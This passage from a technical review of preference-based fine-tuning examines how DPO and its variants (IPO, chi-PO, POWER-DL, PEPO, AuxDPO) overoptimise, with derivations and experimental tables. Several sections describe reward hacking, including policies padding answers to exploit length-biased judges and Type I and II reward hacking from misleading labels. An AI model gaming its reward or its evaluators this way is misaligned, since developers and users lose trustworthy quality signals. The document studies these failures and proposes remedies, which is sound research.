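where the sum runs over every token $z$ that could come next, and most of these never follow that text in the data. Training therefore depends on the model's guesses about unseen continuations even though it never samples any. For small $\beta$ the term is close to the largest $Q$, so a single overestimated token can distort it. This would fit the stronger overoptimisation at small $\beta$, but it is an interpretation of the results, and the win-rate curves don't test it.

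Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the uncompared responses of a real language model, so Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem in which they could. It was a tree with three choices at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three sequences and then trained it on a single comparison between two of them. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison, where it tended to concentrate on a few. The DPO runs were noisy, and in some the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. Training on one comparison is a deliberately extreme case, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size in practice.

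### Likelihood and two warning signs

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, put the likelihood of the chosen responses on the horizontal axis instead of KL divergence. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private set of over 100,000 comparisons. They ran DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. They measured quality on 433 prompts. For each prompt, a closed reward model gave a score $r_v$ to the trained model's answer and $r_c$ to an answer from a competitor such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The "win probability" is $\sigma(r_v - r_c)$.

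The best checkpoints usually gave chosen responses a middling likelihood. Making those responses more probable, or widening the gap between chosen and rejected ones, didn't reliably help. With DPO and IPO, runs with very wide gaps often got worse after about 1,000 steps (32,000 comparisons, or roughly half an epoch of UltraFeedback). A quadratic curve fitted to the results had about 25% less error than a straight line, but some of that improvement is automatic because a quadratic can never fit worse than a line.

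According to Shi and colleagues, lower likelihood for the chosen responses helps because the model writes more varied text and handles unfamiliar prompts better. But on two sets of factual questions, models that gave the chosen responses higher likelihood answered more accurately. The best checkpoint therefore depends on what the model is for, and a single quality score does not capture this.

They propose two signs that training has gone too far, and neither needs a judge. One is a reversal in the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens:

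$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

An example with only two candidate tokens shows why. Suppose that training lowers the probability of the chosen response's token from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit and then returns to 0.47, even though the token's probability falls throughout. The first drop makes the model's output more varied, and the second makes the model confident in the other token. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as the win probability.

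The hinge runs didn't follow this pattern. Their entropy kept rising, but the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so the model sampled unlikely tokens more often. Sampling these tokens can lead to errors such as switching language in the middle of an answer.

Low entropy alone does not show overoptimisation, because a model that has become rightly confident also has low entropy. The useful sign is entropy that rises and then starts to fall while the chosen responses are still losing likelihood. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold, but a threshold that suits one task may be wrong for another, such as picking a random number, where the distribution should be broad.

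### Ranking responses that nobody compared

In theory, DPO learns the same kind of reward as a separate reward model would. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested whether the two are equally accurate on new responses. This accuracy matters for DPO because its implicit reward is a log ratio of probabilities. If that reward is too high for a response outside the preference data, the policy also generates that response too often.

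One study used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to relabel pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. It then trained DPO policies and separate reward models, called explicit preference models, from the same fine-tuned Pythia models. For each test prompt, both kinds of model picked the best and worst of between 2 and 16 sampled responses. The separate reward models agreed with the gold model more often than the DPO policies did, at every number of responses. The reward models' predicted probabilities on held-out pairs were also closer to the true ones.

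Some of the separate reward model's advantage could come from its training settings. According to the main text, all experiments shared a learning rate and batch size, but the appendix lists a learning rate for the reward model ten times that of the policies and a batch twice as large.

In another experiment from the paper, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the training labels, so that the pairs contained nothing to learn. They trained a separate reward model and a DPO model, both using Pythia-1.4B, for three epochs at the same learning rate. The reward model's loss stayed near $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the value for guessing. DPO's training loss fell close to zero, so it had memorised the random labels, and its loss on correctly labelled held-out pairs rose well above the guessing level.

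Zhang and colleagues explain this by the form of the output. A separate reward model turns its final hidden state into one number with about 2,000 parameters. The implicit reward is a sum of log ratios over every token, computed through an output layer of about 103 million parameters. They conclude that the implicit form can represent more functions and so needs more data. Their theorem supports this only loosely. For a model chosen by maximum likelihood from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the true one, it bounds the average error in the predicted preferences, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

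$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. A larger set has a looser bound, but a looser bound doesn't prove a larger error. The theorem also concerns responses from the distribution that supplied the training pairs, so it can't predict errors on text from a policy that has drifted away. Nor does the coin-flip test prove that a separate reward model is unable to memorise. Both models have a backbone of over a billion parameters, and a longer run might have changed the result.

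The clearest practical evidence comes from iterative DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes new responses, a preference model labels them, and DPO trains on the new labels. Zhang and colleagues ran it for three rounds and changed only the labeller. They averaged two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's chosen responses:

| Training on Pythia-2.8B | Average win rate |
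|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs only | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO, labels from the implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO, labels from a separate reward model | 72.7% |

New responses helped a little even when the implicit reward labelled them, and labelling them with the separate reward model added almost six points more. Both models learned from the same original comparisons, so the difference comes from how each generalises to responses that nobody had compared.

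A separate reward model can also fail badly. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, three rounds of iterative DPO reduced the average win rate to 11.3%, while DPO on the original pairs reached 37.6%. The policy was trained on the reward model's labelling errors and got worse with each round.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect problems with DPO. Its derivation assumes that the policy can represent the exact optimum for any reward. A real network has a fixed set of parameters, and if no setting of them expresses the true reward as an implicit reward, the policy DPO finds is unreliable.

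### How each measure can mislead

A gold reward model is cheap and consistent, but its scores serve as ground truth even when they are wrong. The gold model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was trained on preference pairs from the same dialogue dataset as the policies. If annotators had rewarded some superficial habit, the gold model could learn to reward it and the policies could learn to produce it, so the gold score would rise as the habit became more common. A strongly optimised policy also writes text unlike the gold model's training data, so the gold score is least reliable under strong optimisation, where overoptimisation should appear.

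Judge win rates are a closer measure of what people want, but they don't show how much better or worse each answer is. A policy that writes slightly better answers to 60% of prompts and gibberish for the rest has a win rate of 60%. Judges also tend to rate long answers higher, so the win rate can hide reward hacking if the policy learns to pad its answers. For this reason, AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark, reports a win rate corrected for length.

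The choice of judge also matters. In one test, Zhang and colleagues treated a 7-billion-parameter model's preferences as the ground truth and prompted Gemma 2B to predict them. Gemma 2B was right 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by response length alone. Length explained a much larger share in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the bigger ones. They suspect that a model with little capacity, or little room to move from its reference policy, relies on simple features. But when they added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, the hump remained and may have become more pronounced, so length is only one of the features that a policy can exploit.

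Longer answers can also have causes other than overoptimisation. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found that chosen summaries in the TL;DR data had a median of 32 tokens and rejected ones 30, a small difference that could reflect a real preference for detail. They also warn that developers commonly make the mistake of using the same token for the end of a text and for the padding after it. Fine-tuning then ignores that token, and the model often fails to stop writing. Among Shi and colleagues' checkpoints, length did not correlate significantly with the likelihood of the chosen responses at either model size.

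KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its reference, but not which responses gained or lost probability. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the steady policy learned the preference for A and had a divergence of 0.29. A policy that gives C a probability of 55% and splits the rest equally between A and B has a divergence of 0.30, though it has learned nothing about A and B. The divergence also adds up over tokens. A policy that differs from its reference by 0.2 nats per token has a divergence of 6 on 30-token summaries and 20 on 100-token ones, so a policy can move to the right on the plot just by producing longer responses. KL divergence is still a better horizontal axis than $\beta$, because the same $\beta$ produces different amounts of movement under different losses and in models of different sizes.

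### Overfitting and falling likelihood

In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind. In the coin-flip experiment, a pure case of this, DPO fitted the training labels almost perfectly but did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. A developer can detect ordinary overfitting by setting some comparisons aside for testing.

Held-out comparisons may not reveal overoptimisation. The collapsed SimPO models, for example, generalised well to held-out comparisons but lost the ability to write. The Pythia experiments also suggest that simple memorisation isn't the cause, because quality began to fall during the first epoch. Every batch was still new to the model then, so remembering earlier pairs could not by itself lower the loss on later ones.

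Falling likelihood is a separate phenomenon. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the chosen responses' average implicit reward on held-out data, and found the same hump-shaped curve. On the rising side of the curve, the summaries were getting better while the chosen responses were losing probability. They conclude that falling likelihood is not always harmful and is even necessary for improvement.

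The necessity follows partly from the arithmetic of the average implicit reward, if the reference policy produces text much like the chosen responses. That assumption holds only approximately for TL;DR, whose summaries came from many sources. Huang and colleagues counted 47 different pairings of source models in the training split and 241 in the validation split. Even so, the first part of the hump shows that likelihood can fall while quality improves.

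Quality can also suffer while likelihood stays high, so keeping the chosen responses probable does not guarantee that overoptimisation is avoided. Shi and colleagues added a term to DPO that rewards imitation of the chosen responses. The win probability could drop when this term raised likelihood too far. When the term had little effect on likelihood, quality also changed little.

### Measurements on newer models

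Few curves of this kind appear to have been published for models released in 2025 or 2026, and recent papers still tend to train older models. Zhang and colleagues used Pythia, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, all released in 2023 or 2024. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and had GPT-4 judge summaries of 512 held-out posts. They report that DPO was less robust to overoptimisation than their proposed variant. The model saw the same pairs in every epoch, so memorisation may have contributed, which makes this result harder to interpret than a fall in quality within one epoch.

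The effect of scale is also uncertain. Larger Pythia models overoptimised less, but Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models above 6.9 billion parameters, and three sizes from one family are too few to predict how a model many times larger would behave.

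## Poor coverage and why a KL penalty may not be enough

Quality could fall during training for two reasons. The comparisons may hold too little information to identify a better policy, in which case no training method can help, or the method may use the available information poorly. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation. They consider the KL penalty behind DPO too weak for responses that the data hardly cover, and propose a stronger one.

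### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

Suppose the responses in the dataset came from a distribution $\mu$. The *concentrability coefficient* of a policy $\pi$ measures how well those data cover it:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 if the policy matches the data distribution, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in the data. A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 2 if that response makes up half of the data, and of a million if it makes up a millionth. The coefficient is infinite for a policy that gives any probability to a response the data can't contain, such as C in the three-response example.

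The coefficient is useful because it limits how much a reward's error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Let $e(y)$ be the error of the learned reward on response $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square value on responses from $\mu$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}.$$

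With a coefficient of 4, the average error at most doubles. With a coefficient of a million, it could be a thousand times larger.

If training simply maximises the learned reward, the true reward of the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of that of a good policy $\pi^*$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$. The first term is small whenever the data cover $\pi^*$ well. The second depends on which policy training produces, and maximising the learned reward favours responses whose reward is too high by mistake. A guarantee therefore has to assume the largest coefficient of any policy that the model can represent. Theorists call this *all-policy concentrability*. It is hopeless for language, because a model that can produce a string to which the data distribution gives a probability of $10^{-204}$ has a largest coefficient of at least $10^{204}$.

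*Single-policy concentrability* is a much weaker requirement, under which the number of comparisons needed depends only on $C^{\pi^*}$. A method with such a guarantee does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover most other policies badly. To achieve this, the method needs some form of pessimism, meaning that it marks down a policy whose reward is uncertain.

### A stronger penalty

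One way to be pessimistic is to subtract $\beta C^{\pi}$ from the learned reward. The trained policy's error term then becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}} - \beta C^{\hat\pi}$, which is at most $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, however badly the data cover the policy. A KL penalty gives no such bound, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the possible error depends on the ratio itself. The KL divergence can therefore stay modest while the coefficient becomes very large. Suppose the reference policy supplied the data and gives some response a probability of $10^{-20}$, and training raises this to 10% while scaling everything else down. The KL divergence is only about 4.3, but the coefficient is about $10^{18}$.

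Huang and colleagues assume that the responses came from the reference policy, so $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In that case $C^{\pi}$ is, up to constants, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(C^{\pi} - 1\right).$$

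Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation or chi-PO, puts this divergence through the same change of variables that produced DPO. The chi-squared penalty alone won't do, since its optimal policy can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can't then be recovered from the policy. Adding the KL penalty back keeps every probability positive. The result is DPO with one line changed. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio $z$, chi-PO uses

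$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

It also clips the margin to the interval $[-2R, 2R]$, where $R$ is the assumed range of the true reward, so a pair stops affecting training once its margin is outside that interval.

The extra $z$ in chi-PO's link function greatly changes what the optimal policy can do. At the optimum of either penalised objective, $\beta$ times the link function ($\log z$ for DPO, $\phi(z)$ for chi-PO) equals the reward plus a constant for the prompt. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the link function therefore differs by at most $R/\beta$ between any two responses to the same prompt. Since the ratios average 1 under the reference policy, at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less.

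For DPO, the logarithm of that response's ratio is at most 0, so every other response has $\log z \le R/\beta$, which means $z \le e^{R/\beta}$. For chi-PO, $\phi$ is at most 1 at that response, so every other response has $z + \log z \le 1 + R/\beta$. When $z$ is above 1 its logarithm is positive, which leaves $z \le 1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty allows a response to become about 22,000 times as probable as before, and the mixed penalty allows a factor of at most 11. (Solving $z + \log z = 11$ exactly gives 8.8.)

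### What the penalty does to a wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and $n$ comparisons. For $n = 100$, the reference policy produces a safe response 50% of the time, each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and a filler response the remaining 49%. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the filler has a reward of 0. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but only the data can show which.

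In about 13% of datasets, neither rare response appears at all. The two possible reward functions then fit the comparisons equally well, and the fit may settle on the wrong one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policies for that wrong reward are:

| | Safe response | Wrongly favoured response | Other two | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
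| chi-PO | 93% | 3% | 4% | 0.47 |

DPO and Chi-PO start from the same mistaken reward. DPO favours the response that was never compared with another and ends up worse than the reference policy. It also lowers the probability of both responses in the data, which is the displacement seen in real models. Chi-PO does almost as well as always giving the safe response, which has a reward of 0.5.

A larger $\beta$ would have helped DPO here, since its true reward is 0.42 at $\beta = 0.2$. Huang and colleagues report a more elaborate construction in which no value of $\beta$ works.

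The main theorem gives chi-PO a single-policy guarantee if the policy class contains the optimal policy, the responses come from the reference policy, and differences in implicit reward stay bounded for all pairs of responses, including uncompared ones. Like the DPO loss, the chi-PO loss depends only on the probabilities of the compared responses, and its clipping acts only on compared pairs. Training therefore does not enforce the bound on uncompared pairs, where it matters most. The factor of 11 holds for the optimal policy when the reward is bounded, but it may not hold for a trained network.

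### The summarisation experiment

To test chi-PO, Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on TL;DR, using three random seeds, and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline. The final checkpoints had these win rates:

| $\beta$ | Epochs | chi-PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
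| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With standard settings ($\beta = 0.05$ and one epoch), the methods perform about equally well, given standard errors of one to two points. Chi-PO does better when training is too long or $\beta$ is too small, but it also loses more than eight points when trained for four epochs at the larger $\beta$.

Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ gives chi-PO an advantage, because its penalty consists of the whole KL penalty plus another term. Its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence, so the win rates don't show whether chi-PO gets more quality from the same movement or merely moves less. They do show that chi-PO tolerates a badly chosen $\beta$, which is useful to a developer who can't try many values.

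### One misleading label

Developers often reuse preference datasets whose responses were written by models other than the reference policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two failures that can occur in that case. Both begin with a response that is rare in the data and a label that is wrong by chance.

In *Type I reward hacking*, a poor response looks good. For example, a dataset might cover three responses, with many comparisons involving the best but only one involving the worst. If the true rewards of the two responses in that one comparison differ by 1, a judge will prefer the worse one 27% of the time. When that happens, the only evidence about the worst response favours it, and comparisons among the other responses can't correct the error.

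Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO fail on an example of this kind at every setting of their parameters, and that chi-PO fails for any $\beta$ up to 1/3. However many comparisons there are, with a probability of at least 10% the trained policy's reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't contradict chi-PO's guarantee, because here $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ differ. The coefficient that matters has $\mu$ in the denominator, but the penalty is on the distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which may give the worst response a substantial probability. The penalty then does little to keep the trained policy away from that response.

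*Type II reward hacking* is the reverse, in which a good response looks bad. The starting model may already favour an excellent response that hardly appears in the data. One unlucky label can then train the model to avoid it. In the second example, the starting policy is the best possible, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Ordinary pessimism doesn't address this failure, because it is guaranteed only to match policies that the data cover, and these data don't cover the starting policy.

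These are worst-case examples with three responses whose scores the model can adjust separately. A language model shares parameters between responses, so correct labels on similar pairs may outweigh a wrong label. But the four-response example is more artificial in one important respect because, as Rashidinejad and Tian point out, it needs the model to change its estimate for responses it never trained on.

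### A supervised loss as pessimism

The first proposition leaves out one common method, which is DPO with an added supervised loss on the chosen responses. The addition looks like a crude way to stop their probability from falling, but it also has a derivation. Rashidinejad and Tian build on an adversarial objective that Liu and colleagues (a different group from Liu, Shi and Sun) proposed in 2024. In it, the policy competes against the most unfavourable reward that still fits the comparisons:

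$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]\Big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism, and $\pi'$ is a baseline policy. The baseline is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

Suppose that the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For any fixed reward $r$, the best policy is then the familiar closed-form optimum $\pi_r$, and the first two terms in the bracket add up to $\beta \log Z$. The baseline's expected reward is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})] + \beta \log Z$. The two copies of $\beta \log Z$ cancel, leaving

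$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_r) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

If $\pi'$ is the distribution of chosen responses, the second term is exactly the supervised loss. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, this term selects one under which the optimal policy has little advantage over the chosen responses. A reward that gives some uncompared response a very high score is therefore less likely to be selected. In the three-response example, the term would favour the steady policy over the drifted one.

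The swap is the weak point because, according to Huang and colleagues, the existing guarantees need a convexity condition on the set of available policies, which roughly means that a mixture of two available policies is also available. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, and Huang and colleagues construct an example where, without it, the single-policy guarantee fails for the combined loss. Liu and colleagues' guarantee also requires the data to cover the baseline well. The supervised term doesn't protect against Type II reward hacking, where the chosen response is the wrong one to imitate.

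### POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian's own remedy, POWER, keeps the adversarial objective but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over many responses. With a weight of one over the response's length $|y|$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{\log \pi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l)}{|y_l|} + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)\right)\right] + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}\right].$$

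POWER's objective contains no reference policy, so it does not penalise a good policy for being far from the starting model. In the Type I example, POWER finds the best policy once $\eta$ exceeds about $4.7/(N - 4.7)$ for $N$ comparisons, which is tiny for any real dataset, but it still fails in the Type II example.

The "DL" stands for dynamic labels, which address that second failure. Each label starts at 1, which means full confidence in the recorded preference. During training it drifts towards the value at which the pair's gradient would be zero. For a pair with a single recorded vote, this value is the model's current probability of that preference. If a pair appears often, it changes the model before its label has drifted far, so the model learns the preference. If a pair is rare, its label reaches the model's initial probability before the model has changed much, so training on the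 pair fades out and the model stays close to its starting point there.

The supporting theorem measures how often the same pair recurs. Almost every pair in a language dataset is unique, so any distinction between well-supported and poorly supported labels must come from shared parameters, which the theorem doesn't model.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested POWER-DL on Llama-3-8B in four setups. Two used existing comparisons, from HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) or UltraFeedback (about 61,000). The other two took prompts from the same datasets, sampled new responses from the starting model, and labelled them with a reward model. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

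| | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own samples | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| chi-PO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
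| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

Chi-PO does about as well as DPO, or slightly better, when the responses come from the starting model, and much worse when they come from elsewhere. This fits its theory, although the two kinds of setup also use different starting models. The supervised loss helps in only one of the four setups.

POWER-DL has the best score in every column, though on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, chi-PO beat it in one setup (35.8% to 34.8%). It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from less reward hacking. Like POWER, SimPO averages over length, but it has no pessimistic term, and it still achieves about half of POWER-DL's 13-point lead over DPO in the first column. Dynamic labels add two to four points. Final benchmark scores also can't show whether quality rose and then fell during training.

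### When the source of the data is unknown

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between models as a sign that the data cover a response poorly. This allows pessimism about such responses without knowing how likely the models that generated the data were to produce them. Those probabilities can be unavailable. UltraFeedback's responses, for example, came from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and outsiders can't compute the probabilities that GPT-4 assigns.

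PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one DPO-style policy on each. To save memory, each policy is a small set of additional weights on the same base model. PEPO then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy gives it, after adjusting the policies' probabilities to a common scale. If three policies give one response 30%, 28% and 31%, it counts as 28%. If they give another 40%, 2% and 5%, it counts as 2%. A response that one policy favours because of a quirk in that policy's share of the data therefore loses most of its probability.

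Normalising this distribution over all responses is infeasible, but rejection sampling can draw from it exactly. One policy proposes a response, and the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value any policy assigns to that response, divided by the proposer's value. The more the policies disagree, the more attempts this takes. For the large experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

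The paper proves a single-policy guarantee that needs no knowledge of the data distribution, but only for a finite table of prompts and responses that the model can adjust independently. The number of comparisons required grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the bound is useless for free text. For one prompt with ten possible responses and a 5% risk of failure, the theory also requires 27 policies, whereas two or three worked best in practice. Adding more hurt two of the models because each policy learned from fewer comparisons. The paper describes extending the guarantee to realistic policy classes as the most important open question.

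In the experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, whereas PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best epoch, PEPO's win rate with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for chi-PO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised loss. With Mistral-7B, the win rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, in the same order. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not select its best checkpoint.

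These curves are better evidence about overoptimisation than a final score. But agreement between the policies doesn't guarantee accuracy. If annotators preferred longer answers throughout the dataset, every policy would learn the same habit, and taking the lowest probability would not remove it. PEPO also has to run several policies to generate each answer, and it doesn't produce a single model for developers to train further.

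### Why full coverage can fail

Even perfect coverage doesn't rescue DPO if the model can't represent the right policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* makes this precise. With unlimited data, DPO picks the implicit reward that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, p^{\theta}_{ij}\big),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that judges prefer $i$, $p^{\theta}_{ij}$ is the model's, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the two. If some setting of the parameters makes every term zero, the counts don't matter. If none does, DPO has to compromise, and the counts decide which preferences it sacrifices.

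The paper's example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1}.$$

At the start $\theta = 0$ and each response has a probability of one third, so no policy has a concentrability coefficient above 3. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. Judges prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. At $\beta = 1$ that probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. If nearly all comparisons were instead between the first and second responses, DPO would lower $\theta$ and the average reward would rise to 1.20.

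The failure here comes from combining a rigid model with unbalanced comparisons, not from unlucky labels or too little data. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, $\theta$ would move in the right direction, so the example shows that coverage of individual responses is not enough, not that DPO fails whenever the model is imperfect. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward in every case, because the reward model scores the policy's own responses. Chi-PO's guarantee doesn't apply to the example, since it too assumes that the policy class contains the optimum.

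The proposed fix, AuxDPO, gives each compared response an adjustable offset that can account for the part of the reward the policy can't express. A penalty restricts the offsets to directions that would not change the optimal policy, at least near the reference policy. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% for the base model. The difference is large, but exam accuracy is only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

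### How much reward the comparisons can support

A better penalty can only make fuller use of the data, and the data themselves impose a ceiling. Aouad and colleagues, whose idealised model treats the rewards of responses as independent normal draws, derive one that combines the number of comparisons $M$ with the KL divergence $K$ from the reference policy. If the rewards have standard deviation $s$, no policy can gain more over the reference policy than

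$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses in the whole pool that are suitable answers to a given prompt.

The part with $K$ follows from a standard inequality. For any $t > 0$, a policy at divergence $K$ can raise the average reward by at most $K/t + ts^2/2$, and minimising over $t$ gives $s\sqrt{2K}$. The part with $M$ is the earlier limit on picking the best compared response, now applied only to responses that suit the prompt, of which there are at most $2pM$ on average.

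With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 4.4. The bound also suggests keeping the policy's divergence to at most about 7.6. More movement may bring more reward up to that point, but the comparisons can't support any further gain beyond it, so moving further only exposes the policy to the reward's errors.

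The ceiling keeps the same form when the labels are noisy. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, about a third of them differed from the noiseless ones. The gold reward still grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although the fit was looser ($R^2$ of about 0.95 to 0.96, against 0.97 to 0.99 without noise).

A reward model that generalises well from one response to another could exceed this ceiling. The ceiling also limits only the possible gain, so a policy can stay within the recommended KL divergence and still lose quality, as in the example where a response's probability rose from $10^{-20}$ to 10% at a divergence of 4.3.

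## Fixing the implicit reward of the compared responses

A developer can keep DPO's comparisons and reference policy and set a fixed target for the margin, or for the implicit reward of a single compared response, instead of strengthening the penalty on divergence. Training then pushes that quantity towards the target or above it.

### A finite target for the margin

IPO (identity-mapping preference optimisation), which Azar and colleagues proposed soon after DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a square. With $m$ for the margin, the loss on one pair is

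$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The best margin is therefore 1/2 for any $\beta$. The example pair about the South African president, with log ratios of +2 and −3 at $\beta = 0.1$, has this margin. Its IPO loss is therefore zero, but DPO would keep increasing the margin.

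At large margins, the DPO and IPO gradients point in opposite directions. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, but it always pushes the margin wider. The derivative of IPO's loss with respect to $m$ is $2(m - \tfrac12)/\beta^2$. Above the target of $\tfrac12$, this derivative is positive and grows in proportion to the overshoot, so a gradient step narrows the margin.

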